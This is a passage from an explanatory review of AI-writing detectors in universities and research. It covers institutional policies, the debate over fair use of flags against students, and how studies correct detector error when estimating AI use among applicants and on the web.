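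Some faculty objected that the decision to cancel Turnitin's AI detection relied heavily on a misuse that was already against the rules. Their objection appears in Washington State University Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*. These instructors had used flags as a reason to compare an essay with the student's earlier work, and they asked how the university had measured students' distress. The published response describes the complaints as concerning but gives no numbers. It also accepts that faculty generally don't rely on a detector alone. That can be true even though at least a third of the hearing cases relied on one alone, because most flags probably never lead to a hearing.

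### Policies at other universities

Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI detection and why we're disabling Turnitin's AI detector* (2023), published a few months after Turnitin launched the detector, gives a similar calculation. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, so a 1% false positive rate would have meant about 750 wrong flags. Applying the rate to every paper was more reasonable here because most of the papers predated ChatGPT, which came out at the end of November 2022. Vanderbilt also objected that Turnitin did not explain how the detector worked.

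Many universities have since made the same choice. The University of Waterloo dropped Turnitin's detector in September 2025, and *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites unreliability and bias as the reasons. Davis lists six other large research universities that have banned the detector's use in misconduct cases, including Berkeley and Michigan State. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) quotes Yale's teaching centre, which doesn't endorse detection software, and Cornell, which considers it unlikely to provide a workable solution. Universities sometimes drop detectors for reasons other than accuracy. Arcadia University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026) says the university let its contract lapse because Turnitin had changed the terms.

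Other institutions keep a detector and limit what instructors may conclude from it. The University of Kansas's *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* tells instructors that Turnitin's tool provides "information, not an indictment". *Accessing and Interpreting AI Writing Detection in Canvas (Turnitin)*, published by mdiack for Southern University faculty, explains how to open the detector in the university's course software. In *AI Detectors in College Classrooms*, Sharkey (2026), a critic of the practice, reports seeing colleges increasingly connect Turnitin and Pangram to their course software. These examples don't show which policy is more common.

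### A flag as the start of a conversation

The best argument for keeping detectors comes from teachers who use them without punishing anyone. In *A brief update*, Mills describes opposing detectors for two years before adopting one for online writing courses at the College of Marin in California. Mills changed position after a first-year student kept submitting work that was clearly not his own, along with a document history that showed him typing it. The student admitted using AI only when he learned that an appeal would involve running his writing through a detector.

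Mills now treats a flag as a reason to look at the student's drafts and perhaps arrange a meeting. A student who denies using AI, can discuss the essay and can show how it developed gets the benefit of the doubt. A student who can't discuss it has to rewrite it. In autumn 2025, the detector flagged many more essays than before, and Mills often had to apologise to students. Even so, no student opposed detection in an anonymous survey at the end of the term. Mills acknowledges that knowing their teacher had chosen to use a detector may have influenced the students' answers.

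*AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) similarly argues that in British universities a score can justify a closer look but never a verdict. It adds that universities should publish the false positive rate they assume and should not make students prove their innocence.

### The case against any use

Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, argue that educators should not use AI detectors at all. Nobody can verify a detector's estimate, they say, so a false positive looks exactly like a correct flag, and it is procedurally unfair to make students answer such evidence. Goldbach (2026), who spent years building plagiarism checkers, raises a similar objection in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*.

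It may also be hard to stop a flag from turning into an accusation. The University of Kentucky warns instructors about automation bias, the tendency to treat a machine's output as more accurate than it is. It also describes a "scrutiny asymmetry effect", in which flagged students have to account for their work while others, including those whose AI use the detector missed, do not. A meeting to discuss an essay can feel like an interrogation to a student who knows that a flag prompted it. WSU's hearings support this concern, because a rule against relying on the detector alone did not keep cases that did so from reaching the boards.

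Banning detectors doesn't end suspicion, however. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had labelled as AI-written. When officers thought an essay was more likely AI than human, GPTZero had labelled it as AI-written 68% of the time, so their suspicion only about doubled the odds of an AI label. They also gave suspected essays lower quality ratings, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for a separate measure of quality and for GPTZero's label. An honest applicant could therefore lose marks because their prose sounds like AI, without knowing that anyone suspected them.

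### What divides the two sides

The disagreement is partly about how much harm a false accusation does. In the WSU example where 5% of work is AI-written, the odds that a flagged essay is AI-written are about 4 to 1. Under the rule from the theory section, acting on the flag alone is right only if acting wrongly is less than about 4 times as bad as missing an AI-written essay. A friendly meeting probably meets that condition, but a formal charge doesn't if wrongly charging a student is even 10 times as bad as missing a case. Mills can therefore agree with Bassett and colleagues on a detector's error rates and still disagree with them about using it, because they have different consequences in mind.

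If a false charge is 100 times as bad as a missed case, the instructor also needs independent evidence that multiplies the odds of AI use by a further factor of about 24. Invented references or a student's inability to explain the essay's argument might be strong enough. A feeling that the prose sounds like AI would not be, partly because the instructor and the detector may be reacting to the same predictable wording. Drafts and revision histories are more useful, but the student in Mills's example produced a typing record for work that wasn't his, and an honest student may have kept no drafts.

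Both sides also have to weigh how undetected AI use harms honest students. In a survey that Do cites, the share of UK undergraduates who put AI text directly into their assessed work rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026. Goldbach cites research for England's higher education regulator which found that students can use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with little engagement. If grades stop reflecting what students know, honest students' grades lose value too. But the harm varies by setting. Isley and colleagues studied one programme's 2023 and 2024 admissions cycles and found that each AI-written essay was associated with a drop of about 1.5 percentage points in an applicant's chance of admission, after adjusting for several hundred characteristics. Honest applicants to that programme apparently did not lose places to AI users on average, although some unmeasured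 difference between the groups could explain the result.

Supervised work reduces undetected AI use without accusing anyone, so the case for detectors is weaker wherever supervision is practical. Supervision is least practical in online courses that students take on their own schedule, and Mills points out that these courses give many working-class students and parents access to college. A detector is most defensible in these courses, provided the teacher will drop the matter when a student can explain the essay. A university that can't make its instructors do this has good reason to do what WSU did.

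### Estimating AI use among applicants

Isley and colleagues used the same kind of detector for a survey. They ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy. Each application included at least five essays, and they counted an applicant as an AI user if GPTZero labelled at least one of them as AI-written with high confidence. They repeated the analysis with Pangram.

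| Year of application | Applicants flagged by GPTZero | Applicants flagged by Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 2021 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 21.8% | 17.4% |
| 2024 | 45.1% | 35.3% |
| 2025 | 56.1% | 45.9% |

The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so the researchers treated flags from the first three years as false positives. That gives GPTZero an average false positive rate of 0.8% per applicant. They could not estimate its miss rate because nobody knows which later applicants used AI. They did not correct the 56.1% figure for either kind of error.

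The formula from the statistics section shows that false negatives affect the 2025 estimate more than false positives do. If GPTZero caught every AI user, correcting for false positives would lower the estimate only from 56% to 55.7%. If it caught 80% of them, the true share would be about 70%. Isley and colleagues therefore think 56% is probably an underestimate.

That conclusion depends on what counts as AI use. GPTZero's "AI written" label includes human drafts that AI has rewritten, and essays from before ChatGPT can't show how often GPTZero applies that label to drafts that AI only lightly edited. The programme prohibited any use of generative AI, so 56% is a fairly safe minimum for the share of applicants who broke the rules, but a less certain minimum for the share who had AI write most of an essay. Pangram's figure is 10 percentage points lower, and false positives can't explain the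 gap because both detectors had so few. Either Pangram missed more AI essays or the two detectors distinguish AI writing from AI editing differently.

### Estimating AI text on the web

Visokay and colleagues corrected for both false positives and false negatives. They ran an open version of Pangram on 5.1 million pages sampled from 71 snapshots of the public web, taken between 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The estimate was 29.5% for .com pages and about 6% for .edu and .gov pages.

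The researchers had set the detector's threshold to flag 1% of human text in standard test collections. Among web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. They suspect that website templates trigger many of these flags. To check whether the flagged pages contained early AI text, they ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. The open version had flagged 1,593 of them, or 8%. The commercial version flagged two, neither of which the open version had flagged. Without a correction, a survey using the open version would have estimated that 8% of the web was AI-written before ChatGPT existed.

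The researchers couldn't measure the miss rate on old pages, so they measured it on collections of text known to be AI-written. They left out one collection that overlapped with the detector's training data. Including it would have raised the measured recall on fully AI-written English text from 72.5% to 89.9% and lowered the estimated share of AI pages by about a fifth. They then used a statistical model to estimate the error rates and the share of AI text together, with different false positive rates for different kinds of page.

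### Why a total can be corrected but a verdict can't

If 1,000 people had applied to the master's programme in 2025, GPTZero would have flagged about 561 of them. If it flagged 0.8% of the roughly 440 who wrote their own essays, about 4 of the flags would be wrong. A researcher can subtract 4 from the total without knowing who those people are. An admissions office that rejected every flagged applicant would also reject those 4. It couldn't identify them from the flags or from the correction, which gives every flagged applicant the same high probability of having used AI.

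A survey can tolerate much less reliable flags than that. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 20% of pages mixing English with another language contained AI text in August 2026. If the detector still wrongly flagged 28.5% of the human-written ones, fewer than half of its flags on such pages would have been correct, even if it caught every page containing AI text. An accusation based on one of those flags would therefore more likely be wrong than right. The 20% estimate can still be accurate, because the number of false positives in a large sample is predictable.

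Stray text or formatting in a file matters little in a survey but can decide an individual case. Before scoring the admissions essays, Isley and colleagues removed formatting marks, headers and copies of the essay questions. This changed GPTZero's label for 1,015 essays, 865 of which had previously been labeled AI-written. A student whose file includes the assignment question might never learn that it affected the label.

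Visokay and colleagues warn against treating a detector's output as a judgement on an author, citing a case involving the Caine Prize for African Writing. In October 2026, the prize put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI. Even an accurate estimate of the share of AI text in published fiction could not show whether this author had used it.

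### When the correction fails

Recall is usually the least reliable input to a correction for detector error. In the model that Visokay and colleagues fitted, the open detector's recall exceeds its false positive rate by up to 97 percentage points for some English-language pages, which implies a recall of at least 97%. In tests on text unlike the detector's training data, recall ranged from 66% to 100%. The model puts the AI share of English-only pages at 33%, with an interval of 32.2% to 33.4%. If recall were 72.5%, the same number of flags would imply a share of about 45% by a rough calculation, far above that interval.

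A second detector could in principle help determine recall, and the researchers also ran Binoculars on pages containing English. In the fitted model, Binoculars flagged AI pages hardly more often than human ones, so it added little information. In tests, the two detectors also tended to miss the same AI texts. The model doesn't allow for this, which the researchers note biases their estimate downwards.

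Comparisons between groups can be wrong even when the overall figure is roughly right. Visokay and colleagues estimated the AI share of non-English pages at 17%, using a recall of 36% measured on text from 2023-era language models. The test collection included no French, Spanish or Japanese. They regard 36% as a minimum. If the real recall were twice as high, the estimate would fall by about half, and the gap between English and non-English pages would be larger than reported.

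The error rates can also go out of date. Testing a detector on pre-2022 writing gives a good estimate of its false positive rate only while people writing without AI still write much as they did then. A new language model can also raise the miss rate without anyone noticing. Researchers who repeat these surveys could have current models write new admissions essays or web pages, in the same languages and formats as the real ones, and measure how many the detector catches. They would still have to guess how heavily real authors edit a model's output.
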